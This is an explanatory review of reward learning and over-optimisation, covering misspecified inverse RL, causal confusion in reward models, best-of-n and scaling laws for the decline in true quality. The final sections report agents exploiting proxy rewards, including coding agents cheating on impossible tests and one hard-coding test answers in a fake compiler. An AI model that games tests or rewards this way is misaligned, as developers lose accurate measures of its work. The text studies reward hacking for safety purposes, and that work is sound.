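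In a task with many steps, even a noisy expert's behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined. Suppose a reward adds 5 for turning left at a fork, which leads into shallows, and subtracts 5 when the boat leaves the shallows. Without discounting, the two amounts cancel, so the expert behaves the same with or without them. If the river later changes course and the left turn leads to open water, the agent can gain the 5 without ever losing it. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), demonstrations in a single environment cannot settle this effect, known as potential shaping, or the reward in places the expert cannot reach.

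Villin and colleagues measured the consequences in small simulated environments that shared a reward but differed in where each action led. They gathered 100 demonstrations in one environment, inferred a reward, and trained a new policy on it in each of 1,000 unseen environments. In the worst of these, the policy fell 0.244 short of the best possible performance. A clone of the expert fell 0.200 short, so the inferred reward transferred slightly worse than plain copying. The shortfall dropped to 0.126 when the 100 demonstrations came from ten varied environments, with an algorithm choosing the most informative environment each time. In a further test with mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes with unreachable goals. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

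Using several imperfect demonstrators can also narrow the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues set an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall and discard any reward under which a demonstrator exceeds its limit. They scale each reward so that its values are non-negative and add up to 1. In the three-action task, suppose a second demonstrator always takes B and falls short by at most 0.1. That rules out the reward of 1, 0 and 0, under which B falls short by 1, but keeps the reward of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, under which B falls short by 0.05.

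Kim and colleagues proved that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

ε < α / n

where ε is the limit on the new demonstrator's shortfall, α is the share of that demonstrator's behaviour that nobody had shown before, and n is the number of situation-action pairs already seen. Here n is 1, because only A had appeared. A demonstrator who always takes B has an α of 1, so any limit below 1 helps. One who takes B 30 per cent of the time and A otherwise needs a limit below 0.3.

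Limits of this kind can never exclude a constant reward, because no demonstrator is suboptimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore add separate rules for choosing among the rewards that the limits allow. A limit that is too tight is worse, since it can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues also constructed data on which the demonstrators, taken together, come as close to optimal behaviour as one would likely want. Even so, under the reward inferred by a standard noisy-expert method or a T-REX-style ranking, the truly best policy is suboptimal by a fixed amount. They chose these cases to make the other methods fail, so the proof shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

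### Wrong assumptions about the expert

Skalse observes that a complete account of how people's goals lead to their actions would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Any rule linking goals to actions that is simple enough for an algorithm to use will be wrong to some degree.

Villin and colleagues analysed an expert who acts on a slightly wrong reward, for example a person who is a little mistaken about the task. Up to constant factors, the agent's shortfall is at most

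estimation error + the expert's own shortfall

More demonstrations reduce the estimation error but don't remove the expert's shortfall. Suppose an expert believes that hugging the bank saves time, when it adds two seconds a lap. More laps give a more precise estimate of a reward that favours hugging the bank, and an agent trained on that reward will also lose two seconds a lap. Even with unlimited data, this method yields an agent only about as good as the expert.

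The same analysis covers an expert who is more or less consistent than the algorithm assumes. The added shortfall grows at most with the square of the relative error in the assumed consistency, so small errors add little. An error of 10 per cent adds at most 0.01 times a constant that depends on the task, and an error of 50 per cent adds at most 0.25 times that constant.

Other mistaken assumptions are more serious. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which wrong assumptions still lead, given unlimited data, to a reward that has the correct optimal policies or ranks all policies correctly. It finds that methods that assume an optimal expert are highly sensitive to error, while methods that assume better actions are exponentially more likely tolerate at least moderate error. None of the standard assumptions is robust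 to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of where actions lead.

Suppose an expert takes 1 point now over a larger prize ten steps away. At a discount factor of 0.9, the prize shrinks to 35 per cent of its value over ten steps, so the choice implies that it is worth less than 2.9 points. At 0.99, the prize keeps 90 per cent of its value, and the same choice implies that it is worth less than 1.1. An expert who discounts at 0.9 would pass up a prize of 2, and an algorithm that assumes 0.99 would then undervalue that prize by almost half. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate's standard is strict, though, because it counts any change in the best policies or the ranking as a failure, even if it loses little reward.

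In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a pessimistic theorem about how large the error in the inferred reward can be when actions are continuous, as with steering angles. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct an expert who is as close as desired to the assumed model in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This expert departs from the model only at the exact actions in the recordings. If a recorded angle is 12.31 degrees, the expert strongly favours it over 12.30 or 12.32, which real people are unlikely to do.

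Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem does not apply to such experts. It assumes, roughly, that once increasing part of the reward makes an action less likely, increasing that part further does not make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the expert's policy and the assumed one, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.1 nats, the error is at most 0.4. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition. In their experiments with grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, however, small errors in the model of the expert did not cause large errors in the reward, either with simulated biases or with human demonstrations.

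This is good evidence that a better model of the expert usually gives a better reward. It does not show that the agent will perform well, because Hong and colleagues measured error in the reward's parameters. They chose this measure because, in some environments, small differences between the learned and true rewards cause large differences in performance.

### Features that accompany success

Comparisons can mislead a reward model even when every label is correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

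The researchers ran an expert policy at six levels of randomness, from no random actions to only random actions, and collected 324 recordings. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs of recordings. A small neural network learned a reward from these labels, and an agent trained on that reward for a million steps. The table compares this agent with one that trained on the true reward.

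| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return, trained on learned reward | Learned return, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the agent that could do the task. So the reinforcement learning had worked, and the failure came from the learned reward.

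In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. Moving it forward was almost always an improvement, so the network learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness to the mouth. The agent then moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. In Reacher, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The agent then spun its arm so much faster than in any recording that the speed term outweighed the rest of the reward despite its small weight.

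Joint speed is a distractor in Reacher, an input to the network that does not affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such features, the agent improved almost in proportion to the number removed. This did not help in Feeding, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs is therefore only a partial remedy, and it requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant.

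Tien and colleagues then simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. One made random errors, mostly when the two recordings were close in quality. Another gave less weight to the early part of each recording, another skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad, and the last gave the wrong answer a tenth of the time. Agents did much worse when their rewards were learned from these labels. Yet the reward models trained with random errors or skipped pairs were at least as accurate on test data as the model trained on perfect labels.

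To see why, the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance whose value depends on the behaviour used to compute it. On the training recordings from Feeding, the reward learned from labels with random errors was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the trained agents' behaviour, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). A larger network also brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the recordings but took it further away on the agents' behaviour.

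These results seem to conflict with T-REX, which tolerated wrong labels on up to 15 per cent of pairs on Hopper. The difference probably lies in the task. Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, where the reward learned from their larger datasets agreed reasonably well with the true one. They attribute this to the true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed, which was a direct input to the network. The goal in the T-REX Hopper experiments was also to move forward. Success on running robots is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on tasks that combine several requirements.

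The largest failure occurred in another Feeding experiment, where the labels still took spilled food into account but the reward model's input left out the food. Success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth while spilling its contents. An agent with the same restricted input but the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so only the reward model needed the missing information. Tien and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence, summed in both directions, between the behaviour in the reward model's training data and the agent's behaviour. It rose from 4.7 with the food included in the input to 45.7 without it.

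Tien and colleagues used simple simulated tasks and fixed each reward before training the agent, so the agents' success rates do not indicate how well systems that collect new labels during training would do. But the experiments show that a reward can be unsafe to maximise even when it is highly accurate on held-out comparisons.

### Low test error and high regret

Suppose every state is truly worth 1 per step except one, which is worth 0. A reward model is exact everywhere else but rates this state at 10. If the state makes up 0.1 per cent of the test data, the average test error is only 0.001 × 10, or 0.01. But the best policy under the learned reward is to go to that state and stay, so the average error over that policy's behaviour approaches 10, a thousand times the test figure. If the agent starts in that state and the discount factor is 0.99, its true return is 0, while the best possible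 policy earns about 100. The gap between these two returns, called regret, is therefore about 100.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low average error on the test data guarantees low worst-case regret. They also proved that for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

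In the example, the overvalued state stops attracting the agent once its rating falls below 1, which happens when the average error is below 0.001. If the state made up only a millionth of the data, the average error would have to be below 0.000001. Each case has a safe level of error, but that level depends on how well the data cover the states the agent could reach. If the data omit the state altogether, the agent could still be drawn to it even with a test error of zero.

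Coverage also affects the condition Brown and colleagues proved for beating the demonstrator, which depends on e, the largest error at any state. This error can be as large as the average error divided by the rarest state's share of the data, which here is 0.01 / 0.001, or 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the condition would then require the demonstrator to fall short of the optimal policy by more than 2 × 10 × 100, or 2,000. No policy in the example can earn more than 100, so the guarantee could never apply, despite the excellent test result.

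This is especially a problem for agents meant to surpass their demonstrators. Behaviour much better than the expert's is rare or absent in the data, so a test on those data gives it little or no weight. Adding random actions, as Tien and colleagues did, makes the data more varied, but most of the behaviour it adds is bad.

### Proxies that are safe to optimise

No learned reward is likely to be free of error, so it would help to know which errors are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a strict test. They call a reward that stands in for the true one a proxy. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

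J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the true one.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although its true reward is 1 and theirs is 2. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot does not choose at random whether to clean a room.

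The second proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time, and nothing the rest of the time, earns 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same problem arises in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and small changes to the policy can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless both returns increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift will raise one and lower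 the other. Considering only policies that score near the top of the proxy does not help, because small shifts are still possible among them.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor identical to the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem. The theorem fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one straight line, as they do for any list of two policies. Any reward must rise along the line, fall along it or stay constant, so a proxy that isn't constant ranks the policies either exactly right or exactly backwards.

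Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers cannot safely optimise them. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking that policy before deployment. But they describe their definition as "arguably too strict", because it counts policies that training would almost never find, including ones with a low proxy return and a high true return. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if the proxy undervalues that. A reward is hackable if a harmful change is possible, however small or unlikely.

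Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive". They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as one that imitates people. In traffic control, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated in ordinary driving. Under their definition, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy achieved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls this definition less strict than the earlier one.

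The looser definition is closer to what developers need, since they want to know whether training made things worse. But a high correlation does not make a proxy safe. Suppose the state that the model overvalued by 10 makes up 0.1 per cent of the base policy's behaviour and has a true reward 1 below the average. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 elsewhere, the correlation is still about 0.95. Yet an agent that maximises the proxy by staying in that state does worse than the base policy.

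The threshold also excludes some declines in true score. In the earlier example, the agent's true score peaks at 150 and ends at 120. If the base policy scored 100, Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this decline as hacking, because the agent still finishes above the base policy.

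## How true performance rises and then falls as optimisation continues

In a typical case of over-optimisation, an agent's true score might climb from 100 to 150 and then drop to 120 while its learned reward keeps rising. Random errors in the learned reward explain why it overestimates the agent's performance, but they don't by themselves explain the drop. The true score drops only if the reward model gives its highest scores to behaviour that is worse than behaviour it scores slightly lower. Researchers have measured the whole curve in experiments where a large network stands in for human judges, and recent work relates the height of the peak to the amount of data used to train the reward model.

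### The winner's curse

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question and a reward model scores them. The answers' true quality follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true quality plus an independent Gaussian error with the same standard deviation, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 Gaussian draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring answer has an average score of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only 1.8.

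The top answer is partly good and partly lucky. Quality and error vary equally here, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. More generally, Gao and colleagues prove that when both are Gaussian with an average of zero, an answer with learned score s has an expected true quality of

s × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error. If E is three times V, only a quarter of a high score is real.

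*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The table shows how the effect grows with the number of answers.

| Number of answers | Learned score of the top answer | True quality of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
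| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The gap between the two columns widens, but true quality never falls, because it is a fixed share of a rising score. A developer who trusted the learned score would overestimate the quality of the answers, but would still get better ones by generating more.

### What makes true quality fall

The procedure in this example is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest learned score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when it makes results worse. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at position u in the learned ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

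∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is a weight that shifts towards the top as n grows. With 64 answers, the chosen one comes from the top 1 per cent of the ranking almost half the time. If Q rises all the way to the top, more answers never hurt. If Q bends down near the top, quality can fall once n is large enough for the choice to come mostly from the bad region. A fault confined to the top 0.1 per cent has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

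One possible cause of the fall is that the reward model makes larger errors on bad answers than on good ones. Suppose half the answers are good, with learned scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and half are bad, with scores averaging 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 1 has a 77 per cent chance of being good. At a score of 2 the chance is 67 per cent, and at 3 it is only 6 per cent, because bad answers score that high more often than good ones do. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers typically scores about 3, so it is much less likely to be good than an answer picked at random.

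Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n can do worse than random choice when the learned score has Gaussian errors whose variance is largest at low true quality. This condition seems realistic, since a reward model trained mostly on sensible answers will probably be least reliable on strange ones. In one simulation where true quality fell, the learned score still had a ranking accuracy of 83 per cent.

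Quality can also fall when a learned pattern stops holding outside the training data, as it did for the robot that moved the spoon past the patient's mouth. If longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get. A policy trained on that reward first improves by adding useful detail, then gets worse as it adds padding. Gao and colleagues expected failures of this kind to cause most of the decline they measured.

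The change in true quality also depends on the shape of the error distribution. True quality levels off when errors follow a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often than a Gaussian does, and it can return to its starting level when the errors are still heavier-tailed. There is also a geometric explanation, in which the limits on possible behaviour turn a policy away from changes that would improve both the true and learned rewards.

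Even Gaussian noise can lead a system to lower its true performance if nearly every available change is harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers true performance by an amount e, when measurements have a standard error of e. The change looks like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases, the measurement overstates its effect by 1.53e on average, giving an apparent gain of 0.53e despite a true loss of e. If nearly all available changes were like this, a system that adopted every apparent improvement would get steadily worse.

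Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, true quality under best-of-n can only rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is too strong if Q itself turns more than once. If Q rises, falls and rises again, the best-of-n curve can also have two turning points, so a developer who stops at the first decline may miss a later recovery.

### The gold-model experiments

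Gao and colleagues used simulated feedback to measure the whole curve. They began with GPT-3 language models trained to imitate human-written answers, so their reference policy imitated the expert. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these labels.

The researchers then optimised a policy against each small model, using either best-of-n or the PPO algorithm, and recorded the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score continued to climb. They described the gold score with two formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

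best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. The coefficient α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how strongly it declines with distance. Both values differ between methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. That prediction is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

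Results for individual questions are much less orderly than the averages. Given ten answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

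Performance also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train a policy directly on comparisons, and the policy's own probabilities imply a reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. When they allowed the policy to move far from the reference, most runs did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so there is more support for the general shape than for either exact formula.

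### Where the peak lies

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α² / (4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α / β, twice the distance to the peak. The table shows an example with α = 1 and β = 0.2. Its third column gives the number of answers needed, calculated from the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers needed, n | True gain |
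|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 12 million billion | −1.2 |

If the reference policy performs at the expert's level, the policy at d = 4 is still better than the expert but has lost a third of its best gain. Beyond d = 5 it is worse than the expert. Few developers would generate enough answers to get that far with these coefficients, though the peak would come at a smaller d with a poorer reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the formula linking n to KL divergence gives an upper bound, so the true distance may be smaller than the table shows.

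For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain at this peak is β times the distance d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The gain always returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance to the peak, compared with twice that distance for best-of-n. The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

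Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so a safe KL distance for one method does not carry over to the other. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the reference policy already produces. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so changes accumulate, including changes that affect neither the learned nor the gold reward. When they plotted gold score against learned score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

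Many reward models show no decline at the small values of n that are common in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. The top eighth of the learned ranking was less accurate than the answers as a whole in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing short programs. Eurus-RM-7B was most accurate at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others, including Nemotron-340B, one of the largest reward models tested, already lowered accuracy at n = 2. These results cannot rule out a decline at larger n, because a fault in the top 0.1 per cent of the ranking would hardly show among 32 answers.

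### Reward model size, data and a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that true performance peaked higher and declined more slowly with larger reward models. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size and β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore helped mainly by reducing the harm from errors far from the starting policy, where an agent has to go to surpass its expert.

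Larger reward models also helped in more recent work. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used them to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3 per cent higher. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter gold model to rate the results. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a judge of its own size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

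A judge's accuracy on fixed test data predicted the trained policy's true performance less well than the judge's size did. In the same study, one judge was 79.2 per cent accurate partway through its own training and 82.3 per cent accurate at the end, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered at once, yet the policies they trained reached a lower peak in seven of eight comparisons. A different language model checked some of these stories, but the results were inconclusive, so the lower peaks may depend on the choice of gold model.

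In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above the 2,000 threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect.

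Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near the reference. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the reference, policies trained with the penalty had a higher learned score than those trained without it, but the same gold score. The penalty therefore did not change the best achievable gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also calculated that periodically retraining the reward model would delay the decline in gold score.

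A penalty that is too strong can stop training before the peak. When Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly they constrained their policies, the peak gold rating rose from 357 under the strongest setting to 1,122 under the weakest. Over that range, a developer who tightened the constraint for safety would have given up real improvement.

### How much distance the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found a formula for the effect of data. Suppose a reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy can move at most K nats from the reference policy. The best achievable gain in true reward then grows in proportion to

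√( min{ K, log M } )

The distance limits the gain when K is smaller than log M, but once K is larger, the data limit the gain and moving further brings no benefit.

The proof uses a simplified world with a large pool of possible answers. The true reward of each answer is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability p, and the reference policy chooses among the relevant answers without any information about their rewards. Under these assumptions, whatever method turns the comparisons into a policy,

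gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The first half of the proof limits the gain using the policy's distance from the reference policy. Very good answers are rare under the reference policy, and a policy within K nats of it can make them only so much more common. By a standard inequality, the gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K).

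The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside them yields only the average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws, which has an expected value of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the overall bound is the smaller of the two.

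Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. They pick about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. A million comparisons would rank about 1,400 answers. For each question, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant ranked answers at random and returns the highest-ranked one, which uses no more than K nats. For large budgets, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. If the labels are noisy, the gain still grows at the same rate when answers are ranked by the share of comparisons they win.

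The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. The table assumes that the policy can move as far as the data allow.

| Comparisons, M | log M | √(log M) | Extra gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | – |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 | 10% |

Ten times more data adds only log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the distance the policy can usefully move from its starting point. Doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion.

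To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true gain that best-of-n reached at any n. With the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, and when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

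The experiment is strong evidence for diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root. A line in plain log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest model, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root. The square root fitted better for the larger reward models when labels had no noise. The researchers increased M by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results do not separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied questions. The fitted lines also include a constant, so the percentages in the table are only a guide to what a real system would gain.

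The theorem explains why gains stop but not why performance falls. The proof assumes that the reward model gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. The policy's expected learned and true rewards are then equal, so moving too far would be useless but harmless. Real reward models don't meet this assumption, and their errors cause the decline. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), but nobody knows p for a real set of questions, so their advice is more useful for adjusting a distance that already works as the dataset grows than for choosing the first one.

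### More capable agents

A more capable agent can search more thoroughly for behaviour with a high learned reward. It may find better ways to do the task, to exploit the reward's errors, or both. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examined this with nine hand-written rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Each reward differed from the true one in a plausible way. The study varied the size of the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

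In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, which the researchers call a phase transition. One of the four involved cars joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey, but the written reward was for a high average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

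A car can raise the written reward, which is the average speed of all cars, by not merging onto the motorway. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 30 and it travels at 0, so the average is 28.6, but the waiting car never arrives. A developer who had tested only the small agents would have thought this reward safe.

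Pan and colleagues also varied other sources of capability. In Riverraid, both rewards rose at first, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. Finer control of acceleration in the traffic task lowered the true reward and left the written reward about the same. More testing for infection in the epidemic task had a similar but smaller effect.

Greater capability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, one written reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose. The written and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases that went wrong, so correlation alone does not make a reward safe.

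These rewards were fixed by hand, whereas a learned reward can improve along with the agent. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging only the policy had little effect, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between learned and gold scores. The larger one gained less because it performed better to begin with. Rafailov and colleagues found that models with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than models with 1 billion, and that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. In their methods the policy also supplies the implied reward, so a larger model improves both.

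Raychev and colleagues held the judge at 4 billion parameters and enlarged only the policy. Larger policies did better when the judge answered at once. When the judge reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of any size but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320. The smaller ones were still improving near the end of training, at about step 460, so a stopping point chosen for one of them would have been far too late for the largest policy.

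Evidence from language model agents is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold like those in the traffic simulation, with substantial reward hacking at 7 billion parameters and more at 14 billion. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden safety measure at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models were competent enough from the start to settle on a rewarding strategy before they explored safer ones.

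*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. More capable models generally cheated more often, and GPT-5, the strongest tested, cheated in 54 per cent of one set of tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and less capable model.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*. They asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size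 explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The first programming study isolates agents' willingness and ability to cheat, because cheating is the only way to pass its impossible tests. The second measures the gap between results on visible and hidden tests. That gap can come from deliberate cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, but it can also come from a genuine attempt that doesn't work properly. Stronger models write fewer broken programs, which narrows the gap even if they are no less inclined to cheat. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap persisted as the search continued, and in several settings the worst cases grew worse.

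## Frozen, co-trained and retrained reward models

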